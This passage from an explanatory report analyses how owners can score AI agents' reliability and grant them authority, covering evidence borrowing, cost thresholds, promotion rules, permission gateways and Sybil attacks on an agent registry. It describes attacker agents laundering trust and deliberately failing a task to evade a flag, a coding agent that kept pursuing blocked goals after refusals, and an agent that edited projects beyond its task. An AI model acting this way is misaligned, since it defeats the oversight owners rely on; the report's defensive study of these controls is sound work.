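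The attacker can also corrupt the test that the assessor uses to decide whether to use scoped scores. The attacker's perfect notes make it look like the best agent overall, so the apparent gain from choosing by app falls from 0.19 to −0.06. An assessor who trusted that result would switch to a global score, on which the attacker also ranks first.

### Which defences work

Xia and Wang tried four defences, and three of them left regret at 0.94.

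Capping the borrowed evidence fails for the same reason as weakening the coupling. If at most ten note tasks count, the cap applies to both successes and attempts, so the attacker's success rate is still 100%.

Adaptive coupling fails here because it measures whether honest agents who are skilled in one app also tend to be skilled in another, and in this case they do. The coupling drops only from 0.1 to about 0.086 and then cancels out. The method protected the simulated assessor from irrelevant evidence, but it doesn't stop an attacker from picking a scope where trust is easy to earn and that is closely related to the target.

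A rule that flagged agents with flawless note records and no phone attempts caught every attacker in the test, with no false alarms. But the flag only helps if the assessor acts on it, and an attacker that knew the rule could evade it by failing one note task on purpose.

The defence that worked was to borrow evidence from another scope only for agents with at least one direct attempt in the target scope. This cut the regret to zero and kept the full honest gain of 0.19.

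An attacker can get past this requirement by attempting one phone task and failing it. Its score is then only 0.09 with one note success, but it rises as the notes accumulate. With 64 note successes it is

(0 + 0.1 × 64) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 64) = 0.86

which was enough to attract the phone tasks again. With two or more failed phone tasks, the attacker did not succeed with up to 64 notes, which was as far as Xia and Wang went. But by their formula, two failures and 128 note successes also give 0.86. The attacker therefore needs at most another 64 cheap successes for each failure. Xia and Wang call this cost high, but that depends on the scope. If the cheap work is sorting tickets, an agent can do 64 in minutes.

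A slightly competent attacker has an easier route, since one that gets 30% of refunds right has a 30% chance of succeeding at its first. If it succeeds, it meets the requirement with a perfect direct record, and its score is 1 if it has sorted only one ticket correctly.

The requirement also prevents borrowing evidence for honest newcomers, who have the most to gain from it. That seems acceptable, since nobody knows how well borrowed estimates work for them. Kawano and colleagues point out that a shrinkage model can produce an estimate for a scope with no results, but they leave open when such an estimate is reliable.

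The office agent passes because it has three refunds on record, and its score remains 0.96. Requiring some direct evidence prevents the crudest form of laundering, but the owner still doesn't know whether three refunds are enough.

### Adding a prior

The cancellation occurs only when the estimator has no prior. The Beta model's prior adds two imaginary outcomes, which keep the score of an agent with little evidence close to 0.5. Xia and Wang did not test such a model against laundering, so the figures in this comparison come from arithmetic, not experiments.

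Medical statisticians have a standard way to add discounted evidence to a prior, which they call the power prior. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* uses it with the uniform prior, multiplying the earlier successes and failures by a discount between 0 and 1 before adding them to the two imaginary outcomes. If an attacker has only cheap successes and the discount is 0.1, its mean in the target scope is

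(1 + 0.1 × successes) ÷ (2 + 0.1 × successes)

The last column of the table adds a rule that all borrowed evidence together may count as at most two attempts.

| Cheap successes | Xia and Wang's estimator | Beta mean | Beta mean with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The prior stops an attack that relies on a single success. To get a higher mean than an honest agent with 22 correct phone tasks out of 24 and no borrowed evidence, the attacker would need 67 successes on easy tasks. If the assessor ranked agents by their 5% lower bounds, the attacker would need a little over 100. This makes laundering harder, but it still works for an agent that can do easy tasks in bulk.

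Limiting the total borrowed evidence also stops that. Caps fail in Xia and Wang's study because there is no prior to weigh against the capped evidence. With a prior, a cap keeps the attacker's mean at or below 0.75, however much easy work the attacker does.

The prior must have some weight, however. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* includes an example with a prior of 0.01 imaginary successes and 0.01 imaginary failures. With a prior that weak, a single borrowed success at a discount of 0.1 would give an agent a mean of 0.92, and the original problem would almost return.

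A prior also doesn't make the discount easy to choose. These are the results for the office agent, with its three refunds and various discounts on its 500 tickets:

| Discount on tickets | Tickets count as | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 attempts | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 5 attempts | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 50 attempts | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 500 attempts | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Changing the discount from 0 to 0.01 raises the lower bound by 0.21, while changing it from 0.1 to 1 raises it by only about 0.05. Whitehead, Wason and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights*, report a similar difficulty in clinical trials. The number of patients a trial needs often depends on the discount in a highly nonlinear way, so medical experts find it hard to suggest sensible values. An owner who chooses 0.1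 because it sounds small has in effect decided that 500 tickets are as much evidence as 50 refunds.

Those lower bounds are also valid only if the discount is correct. A bound of 0.89 accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that the agent is worse at refunds than at tickets. If the owner limited the borrowed tickets to two attempts, the mean would be 0.85 and the lower bound 0.59.

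Borrowing evidence can also hold a good agent back. At a discount of 0.1, the 20 misrouted tickets count as two failed refunds. To reach a lower bound of 0.95, the agent would need 73 correct refunds in a row, compared with 58 if the owner had ignored the tickets.

### Learning how much to borrow

An assessor can estimate the discount from data instead of choosing it. A hierarchical model treats an agent's reliability in each scope as a draw from a common distribution and estimates how widely the draws vary. Researchers applied such models to trust well before the current generation of agents. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) describes HABIT, a model by Teacy that represents an agent's general behaviour and how informative each source of reputation is.

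The advantage of a hierarchical model against laundering is that a large record in one scope is still only one draw. Suppose reliability varies between scopes around an average of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the Beta model, that knowledge is worth

0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1² − 1 = 8

attempts in a new scope. It is worth eight attempts whether the agent has sorted 500 tickets or five million. With three correct refunds added, the office agent would have a mean of 0.93 and a lower bound of 0.77. The statistical point is the same as in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, where extra runs of the same 20 tasks made those tasks' results more precise but couldn't replace new tasks.

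The protection depends on the model's starting assumptions, before it has data from several scopes. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) proposes a model of this kind for benchmark scores. Its usual setting allows for thousands of imaginary successes and failures, so it treats an AI model's tasks as nearly alike until the data show otherwise. This is reasonable on a benchmark where every AI model attempts every task. But with the same setting, an agent with 24 correct notes and no other record would get a score of about 25/26, or 0.96, for phone tasks, so laundering would succeed again.

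Their demonstration also shows how much a strong assumption can affect a conclusion. In a simulation, Model B had a true success rate of 52.5% on one of three tasks, compared with 50% for Model A, and the two were equal on the others. A method that used only the results could not establish that B was better overall, while the hierarchical one could. But the hierarchical model reached the right conclusion largely because it started from 4,000 imaginary answers per task, which already put B's success rate at about 52.5% and A's at 50%.

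Another approach is to learn how much to discount the evidence by comparing the agent's results in the two scopes. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, as both records grow, disagreement between them drives the weight on the borrowed evidence towards 0, while agreement never brings it fully to 1. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves a similar result for a wide class of models, in which any discrepancy eventually ends the borrowing. Clinical researchers may find this too strict because it discards useful data, but an assessor that grants permissions may prefer it because the agent's ticket record stops counting once there is good evidence that its refund results differ.

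Adaptive coupling learns a pattern from the pool of agents but doesn't check whether a particular agent fits it. Comparing an agent's own records across scopes does check this, but only works when the agent has a record in the target scope. If an agent has handled tickets but no refunds, there are no refund results to compare with its ticket record, so the discount stays at the value set by the assessor's prior.

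All these methods therefore need direct evidence, and the assessor should choose the tasks that supply it, because an agent that chooses which refunds to handle can choose easy ones. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of skewed samples using ratings that people gave to chatbot answers. When their sample included rejected answers about twice as often as others, the estimates stayed biased no matter how many ratings they added, and the stated margins of error became increasingly unreliable.

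For the office agent, direct evidence takes little work to collect. If the owner picks 20 more refunds at random, approves each by hand and finds them all correct, the agent will have 23 correct refunds out of 23. Its lower bound will be 0.88, almost what it would get today by borrowing 500 tickets at a discount of 0.1, and the owner won't need to assume anything about how tickets relate to refunds.

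## Turning a score into permission to act

With 23 correct refunds out of 23, the office agent has a mean of 0.96 and a lower bound of 0.88. Whether the owner should stop checking its refunds also depends on what a check costs and what a mistake costs.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a review costs c and catches every error, while an error that nobody reviews costs L. If the agent's reliability is p, letting it act alone costs (1 − p) × L per task on average, and reviewing every task costs c. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than c, or

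p > 1 − c ÷ L

If a review costs $2, the agent needs a reliability above 0.80 to act alone where an error costs $10, and above 0.98 where an error costs $100. If an error costs less than $2, the threshold is negative because the review costs more than the error it might prevent.

The owner can also use the rule to set a limit on what an agent may do alone. An agent with reliability p should act alone as long as an error costs less than c ÷ (1 − p). For refunds, the mean of 0.96 gives a limit of $50, and the lower bound of 0.88 gives about $17. The lower bound is safer for a standing permission, partly because the record stops growing when the owner stops reviewing, and an overestimate can then go unnoticed for a long time. An owner who keeps reviewing a random sample can use something closer to the mean.

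Real reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only half, a review saves half as much, and the threshold for a $100 error falls from 0.98 to 0.96. The agent then gets authority sooner because the reviews are worse, so before lowering the threshold, the owner should consider whether better reviews are affordable.

The owner can also refuse an action. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agent security, proposes dividing trust by risk and comparing the result with two cut-offs. The agent acts alone if the result is above the higher cut-off, asks a person if it is between the two, and is refused if it is below the lower one. Refusal makes financial sense when the agent's work is worth less than the cost of reviewing it. If a correctly prepared refund saves the owner $5 of effort, paying $2 to review each one is worthwhile only if the agent's reliability is above 0.40.

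Dividing trust by risk works poorly for very reliable agents. If trust means reliability, an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the ratio by only about 1% but halves the expected loss.

### How long a clean record takes

The owner may want to be 95% sure that the agent's reliability is above the threshold. Starting from a uniform prior, after n correct runs and no mistakes, the area of the Beta curve below x is xⁿ⁺¹. The owner needs enough clean runs to bring that area down to 0.05 at the threshold:

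| Cost of an unreviewed error | Reliability needed with a $2 review | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.80 | 13 |
| $100 | 0.98 | 148 |
| $200 | 0.99 | 298 |
| $1,000 | 0.998 | 1,496 |
| $2,000 | 0.999 | 2,994 |

It therefore takes 298 clean runs to be confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,994 to be confident that it is below 0.1%. The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate. Since that rate is c ÷ L, reviewing all the runs costs about 3 × L, whatever the price of one review. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $2, the 148 reviews needed cost $296.

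Good agents will often fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 298 runs without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, the owner needs 472 runs in total to reach the same confidence.

At five refunds a week, 298 refunds take more than a year and 2,994 take over eleven years. The vendor will probably have replaced the model long before then. The uniform prior gives only a 1% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. A more optimistic prior would shorten the wait, but the owner would need grounds for choosing it.

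For rare actions that can cause large losses, it is usually quicker to limit the damage from errors than to prove that the agent rarely makes them. The owner could cap unreviewed refunds, keep backups of anything the agent can delete, or delay each payment by a day to leave time to cancel it. If the delay lets the owner recover $90 of a typical $100 error, the agent needs 13 clean runs instead of 148.

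### Rules for promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) and *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) both propose levels of authority between an owner checking everything an agent does and checking nothing. Both assign these levels to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole, so a sales agent could qualify leads by itself but only draft contract terms.

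| What happens | Digital Apprentice | Agentic Company OS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent watches people work and produces nothing | Observe-only | – |
| The agent drafts, with no effect outside | Sandbox | Shadow |
| A person approves each action first | Draft | Assist |
| The agent acts, and a person checks a sample | – | Autonomous-sampled |
| The agent acts under monitoring or later audit | Autonomous | Full |

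Weber and Taneja base promotion on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct within a window of consecutive outputs. Above the sandbox, a skill moves up a tier only if its correction rate is below a set maximum and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the owner has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then approve the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, the skill must pass the whole test again.

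The published formula requires an agent's correction rate to fall, so the office agent can never qualify for promotion if it never needs a correction. An agent that starts badly and improves can qualify. The test can also rest on little evidence, because Weber and Taneja do not fix the size of the window. One clean window of 20 outputs gives a lower bound of only 0.87.

The demotion rule counts corrections, but people make few of them at the autonomous tier because they intervene only in exceptional cases. A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped looking carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors to test them.

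The paper's pilot measured the quality of answers and didn't test promotion or demotion. It used one collection of professional material, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model scored the answers on six qualities, such as actionability and respect for safety boundaries. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system also had a structured account of how the professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and switching to a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. These results don't show whether agents promoted under the rule would cause less harm than others.

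Larsen and Moghaddam propose keeping each skill's trust level in a version-controlled file. Language-model agents may revise the file's instructions but not the trust level. Only a person can raise the level, while a simple program may lower it after a severe decline. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds need approval whatever the agent's trust level in other areas. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how results should otherwise change a level, and they haven't tested the design.

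Their sampled level would supply some of the evidence that the Digital Apprentice loses at its highest tier. If a review costs $2, checking one refund in ten costs an average of 20 cents per refund. But if the agent starts getting 5% of refunds wrong, the owner should expect about 200 refunds, ten of them wrong, to go through before a check finds an error, so sampling is better suited to small errors than to disastrous ones.

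### Taking authority away quickly

Both designs make authority harder to gain than to lose, which the cost rule supports when errors are expensive. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $2, trusting an agent that is right 90% of the time wastes $8 per task on average, while reviewing a perfect agent wastes $2. Choosing what should trigger a demotion is the hard part.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied this with a policy called TRAP. It combines three measures between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

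readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. An agent moves up one level after three readings in a row that are at least 0.05 above the top of the score range for its current level. If the score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent's authority drops immediately to the level that matches the new score.

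Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with four other policies on 100 simulated histories of 100 readings each, in which conditions worsened suddenly at reading 40 and began to recover at reading 60. The most informative comparison is with a symmetric policy, which requires three readings in a row to either raise or lower authority. TRAP reduced authority immediately, two readings sooner than the symmetric policy.

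TRAP also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 readings of recovery compared with 17.1. These figures measure the time to the first step up, not to the original level. TRAP often cuts authority further, and a lower level needs a lower score for the next step up, which probably explains much of the difference.

They then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 readings. The table shows for how many of the 20 readings from 40 to 59 the agent had more authority than its score justified:

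| How the decline happened | TRAP | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 |
| Over 5 readings | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| Over 10 readings | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.89 | 9.85 |

When readiness declined gradually, TRAP did about as badly as a policy that never changes authority, because only a sudden drop can lower the level. An agent at level 4 with a readiness of 0.68 could lose 0.09 at each of seven readings, end at 0.05 and still be at level 4. Two agents with identical current readings can also have very different authority. Shihab and colleagues describe a pair at levels 0 and 3 that differed only in their previous levels.

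Changing the settings had modest effects. When the margin for promotion rose from 0.03 to 0.07, the average wait for the first step up rose from 9.2 to 12.6 readings. Requiring four readings in a row instead of two raised it from 9.5 to 11.7. With different weights in the score, the wait ranged from 10.0 to 12.6 with no clear pattern. Varying the size of drop that triggers a restriction from 0.05 to 0.15 made no difference to the wait, but the sudden decline averaged 0.31, so every setting detected it.

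The simulation had no real agent, and its levels carried no actual permissions, but the failure under gradual decline follows directly from the rule. An assessor should lower an agent's authority after a sudden drop in its score, and also whenever the score stays too low for the current level. Shihab and colleagues suggest this combination but don't test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which a sudden fall in reputation immediately cancels an agent's access, including access it has passed on to other agents. Access also lapses if the agent no longer meets the required trust measures.

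An agent may need its authority reduced even if its results haven't worsened. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies now. For example, a trading agent may have passed a valid test in calm markets, but that is weak evidence of how it will trade in a crash. In a crash, Shajari's system would cut the agent's trading limit or require approval for its trades. The system also wouldn't assume that an agent keeps its authority when its model changes. New evidence can restore authority, but never above a ceiling that the owner sets. Shajari tested the software only with scripted scenarios in a simulated trading system. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses.

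### Permissions that follow the task

All these designs give an agent more authority as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Others argue that permissions should depend on what each task needs, however good the agent's record. An agent summarising a report doesn't need to send email outside the company, even if it has sent ten thousand emails correctly. Without that permission, it can't send such an email by mistake or because of an attacker. This protection also works from the first day, without waiting for 298 clean runs.

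*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system built on this principle. The system first limits an agent to the permissions its department might need. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires. Finally, fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as database access together with web requests.

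The test used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company, 500 for training and 100 for evaluation. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight the system removed, compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. The department limit alone removed 27.9%. Adding the language model raised this to 84.4%, and the fixed rules removed nothing more.

The 84.4% includes permissions that the agent needed. The full system withheld at least one of these in 23% of the test tasks, so somebody would have to grant it by hand or the task would fail. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable classifier should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be ones the task needs (a precision of 0.90). No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples,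 withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. All the tasks were harmless, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker rewrites the task description to request more permissions.

The rival view seems right about permissions the task doesn't need. No trust score justifies granting them, because they add risk without benefit. But the view leaves open how to handle necessary permissions. Any agent that issues refunds must be able to move money, and a classifier that reads only the request can't tell whether the agent will pay the right customer. An owner should therefore limit the agent's permissions to what the task needs, then use the agent's record to decide how closely to review its use of them.

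Tomašev and colleagues would use both approaches, depending on the stakes. For routine, reversible tasks, an agent with a good enough reputation can have standing permissions. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it gets access only during the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of a task to another agent must pass on only the permissions that part needs.

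### Starting without a record

A new agent has a mean of 0.5 and a 5% lower bound of 0.05. Under the cost rule, a person would have to check almost everything the agent does, so the owner needs a way to gather evidence that takes little time or money.

An agent can build a record faster in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where actions have no outside effect. If the company has 298 old refund cases with known correct outcomes, the agent could work through them in an afternoon instead of a year. This evidence is weaker than a live record of the same length, because old cases may not resemble new ones and the agent may behave differently in a test. Sandbox results are therefore evidence from another scope, and with a discount factor of 0.1, 298 correct sandbox refunds would count as about 30 live ones.

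Another way is to let the agent work alongside a person. In the shadow level of Larsen and Moghaddam, the agent drafts each refund but cannot issue it. If the employee decides before seeing the draft, the owner can compare the two decisions. The comparison uses current cases and risks no money, but it doesn't save any labour yet, and when the two disagree, the employee may be the one who is wrong.

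A supervised trial allows real actions under tight limits. The owner might review every refund at first, then, after 13 correct ones, stop reviewing those where an error would cost at most $10. The agent would start saving work early, and reviews of larger refunds would keep adding to its record. But the owner shouldn't automatically count small refunds as evidence about large ones.

A vendor can also put up a deposit, which it loses if the agent makes a mistake. If an error costs the owner $100 and the owner receives the vendor's $80 deposit, the owner's net loss is $20, and the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.98 to 0.90. Deposits also discourage vendors that know their agents are unreliable. At a fee of $4 per task, a vendor risking $80 makes a profit only if its agent fails less than 5% of the time, ignoring the vendor's other costs.

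A deposit works only if somebody notices the agent's mistakes and can prove them to whoever holds the money. Otherwise, the vendor keeps the fee and the deposit. Deposits also favour vendors with more money, and they offer little protection against an error that costs far more than the deposit, such as deleting a customer database. Guarding against larger losses requires limits on what the agent can do.

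### Enforcing limits outside the agent

An owner cannot rely only on instructing the agent not to issue refunds above $20. Larsen and Moghaddam point out that written rules cannot by themselves restrain a model that fails to follow them or that an attacker has misled.

A limit is more dependable if the payment system enforces it, because the system can block a $50 refund however the agent interprets its instructions. Larsen and Moghaddam route every outside action through one gateway, where ordinary code checks the skill's trust level when the agent tries to act. The gateway reads the level from an approved version of the file, so an agent would gain nothing by altering its working copy. They warn against giving the credentials to the component that reads incoming email and other outside text, because an attacker could hide instructions there.

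Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for checking actions as they happen. They prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever break its permissions. They imagine an agent that runs another program and deletes the computer's files only if that program finishes. Predicting the deletion would require predicting whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible in general. A gateway can still refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it.

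An agent's authority can also change between approval and execution. Shajari describes a trading order that is approved and then waits in a queue. If the agent's limit falls while the order waits, software that relies on the old approval will execute a trade that is no longer allowed. Shajari gives each change of authority a new version number, and the gateway rejects orders approved under an old one. The office agent's payment system could do the same for refunds that were waiting when the owner withdrew the agent's permission.

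Late checks can also be less disruptive. When Noyan applied the rules against dangerous combinations without the language model, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks because they removed permissions before the work began. In 56 of those tasks, the agent did not need both permissions in the forbidden combination. Waiting to block the second permission until the agent tries to use it should avoid most of these failures, though Noyan has not tested this approach.

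An agent that is refused one action may still reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An office agent that can't issue a refund might offer a discount code or store credit instead. An owner who wants to limit how much money the agent gives away has to set a limit that covers all three.

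These controls also leave ordinary mistakes for reviewers to catch. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their gateway checks whether the agent may use a skill, but not what the action contains. A $15 refund to the wrong customer would pass a $20 limit, so catching it would require checking the recipient.

### How practitioners grant permission

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. The answers suggest that people pay more attention to the limits around an agent than to its reputation:

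| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing when the scope of access is clearly bounded | 81.3% |
| More willing when experience or reputation makes them trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrative control of the machine | 56.1% |
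| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

About two thirds of respondents (67.3%) also considered the task, as the rival view recommends, and were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit what they had asked the agent to do. But an agent can do too much with permissions that seemed reasonable. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects as well.

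Trust affected how closely people watched an agent after giving it permission. In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. They were informally promoting the agent, with no required number of successes and no rule for returning to closer review. More than half (56.1%) wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through social media and the researchers' contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The answers are also self-reported. Nearly half of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate among users of the coding tool Claude Code. They also mention an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too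 far.

An assessor should be careful about using approvals as evidence. Someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may trust the agent, or may be tired or in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If a promotion rule counted each click as a success, an agent could earn more authority from work that nobody had checked.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should be able to share in various situations. They built a model that predicted these choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when limited to the cases in which it was most confident. Such a model could spare users many interruptions, but it predicts what a person would choose rather than what would be safe. Participants often granted too much or too little access, and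 even a perfectly accurate model would repeat those mistakes.

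## False identities and false ratings

Vendors have a financial incentive to fake the records used to decide what their agents may do. Direct evidence, such as the 23 refunds that the office agent's owner checked by hand, is hard to fake, but a vendor can fake ratings from strangers much more easily by inventing the raters.

Suppose one agent has got 3 of 10 refunds right, for a Beta mean of 0.33, and its rival has got 9 of 10 right, for a mean of 0.83. An assessor that counts every rating as a real outcome is open to these attacks:

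| Attack | What the weaker agent's vendor does | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing | Drops the agent's identity and registers it under a new one | Its own rises from 0.33 to 0.50 |
| Mutual praise | Trades 40 favourable ratings with another vendor | Its own rises from 0.33 to 0.85 |
| Sham transactions | Buys 40 refund jobs from itself through other accounts and praises them | Its own rises from 0.33 to 0.85, with receipts |
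| False complaints | Reports 20 failures that never happened | The rival's falls from 0.83 to 0.31 |

A vendor can create its own partners for mutual praise. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that appear independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack and argued that a network of strangers can't rule it out. Unless some authority vouches for identities, the network can only make each one prove that it has its own resources, for example by having them all solve puzzles at the same time. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 100 participants.

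### What cheap identities cost honest newcomers

Whitewashing, or returning under a new name to escape a bad record, works whenever newcomers are treated better than agents with bad records. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a game in which players meet a series of partners and can cheat any of them, then return under a new name. They proved that when names are free, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept bad treatment before they are treated as established players.

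For example, suppose a vendor makes a profit of $4 per task and has one chance to steal $40. If newcomers also earn $4 per task, the vendor can steal, re-register and keep earning the same profit. If newcomers earn nothing on their first ten tasks, re-registering costs the vendor $40 in lost profit, so the theft only breaks even. A probation of eleven tasks would therefore deter it. Every honest newcomer would also earn nothing on their first eleven tasks, which is the social cost in the title.

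Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce this problem. A market can charge an entry fee, though that keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it. Or an intermediary can issue each person a single permanent name for that market without revealing who holds it. The second method is harder to apply to software agents, because one company may have good reasons to run a thousand of them.

An assessor that ranks agents by their 5% lower bounds already puts new identities on a kind of probation. The agent with 3 correct refunds out of 10 has a lower bound of about 0.14, while a new identity starts at 0.05, so whitewashing would lower its ranking. An agent that got all ten wrong would rank higher under a new identity, but neither identity would get much work.

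### Why a symmetric score cannot be Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A reputation function is any rule that turns a network of ratings into a score for each participant. It is symmetric if only the pattern of ratings matters, so two participants who swapped places in the network would also swap scores. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can get a better-placed identity by creating fake ones.

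In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network by creating a fake twin of every other participant and having the twins rate each other exactly as the originals do. A symmetric function must then give each twin, including the twin of the most trusted participant, the same score as its original.

The three file-sharing peers used earlier to illustrate EigenTrust show how this works. C, the least trusted, creates twins of A and B, called A′ and B′, and divides its own ratings equally among all four:

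| | A | B | C | A′ | B′ | Held by C in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted peer, C alone | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 | – | – | 0.095 |
| No pre-trusted peer, C with twins | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.095 | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.548 |
| A pre-trusted, C alone | 0.537 | 0.378 | 0.086 | – | – | 0.086 |
| A pre-trusted, C with twins | 0.473 | 0.320 | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.207 |

In the second row, C holds more than half of all the trust, although A and B haven't changed their ratings. The last two rows reserve a fifth of the trust for A. This pre-trusted starting point makes resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem no longer applies, because A has a position its twin can't copy, and neither C nor its twin scores higher than C did alone. But C's total still more than doubles, so a program that assigned work in proportion to scores would send C more of it.

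An assessor can start with itself as the trusted party instead of a network's founder. It trusts its own checks first, then witnesses whose reports have matched those checks. The resulting scores differ between assessors, so they can't serve as a single public score.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, lets anyone create identities and ratings for a small fee. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote it, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

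Registering an agent creates a token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token, so someone could buy a good record instead of earning one. To rate an agent, a client submits a number, up to two tags saying what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with details. The registry's software rejects ratings from the agent's own registered owner and operators but accepts them from any other account. It can also return an agent's average rating, but the person asking must supply the list of reviewers to include.

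*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers present it as the first empirical study of the standard, though they cite earlier ones limited to Ethereum. These are its main numbers:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
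| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent past a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

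Most of the 173,473 registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of identities don't point to any file, and batch transactions created almost half. On BNB Smart Chain, most identities have a valid file, but most of the usable descriptions repeat the same sentence about a trading agent.

### Four conditions for a usable score

The study sets four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it:

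- all the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale;
- a few hostile ratings can't move the average wherever the attacker wants;
- each rating comes from a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent;
- manipulating the average costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

The registry met none of them. It failed the first because the number can represent anything, including a percentage, a response time or revenue in dollars.

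The second failed because the software accepts numbers with up to 38 digits. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating can move the average to any target:

rating needed = (n + 1) × target − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this, but an attacker could still submit several perfect ratings. The number needed is

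perfect ratings needed = n × (target − m) ÷ (100 − target)

rounded up. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more to pass 90. An agent with 50 ratings averaging 80 would need 50, which would cost about 14 cents on Base.

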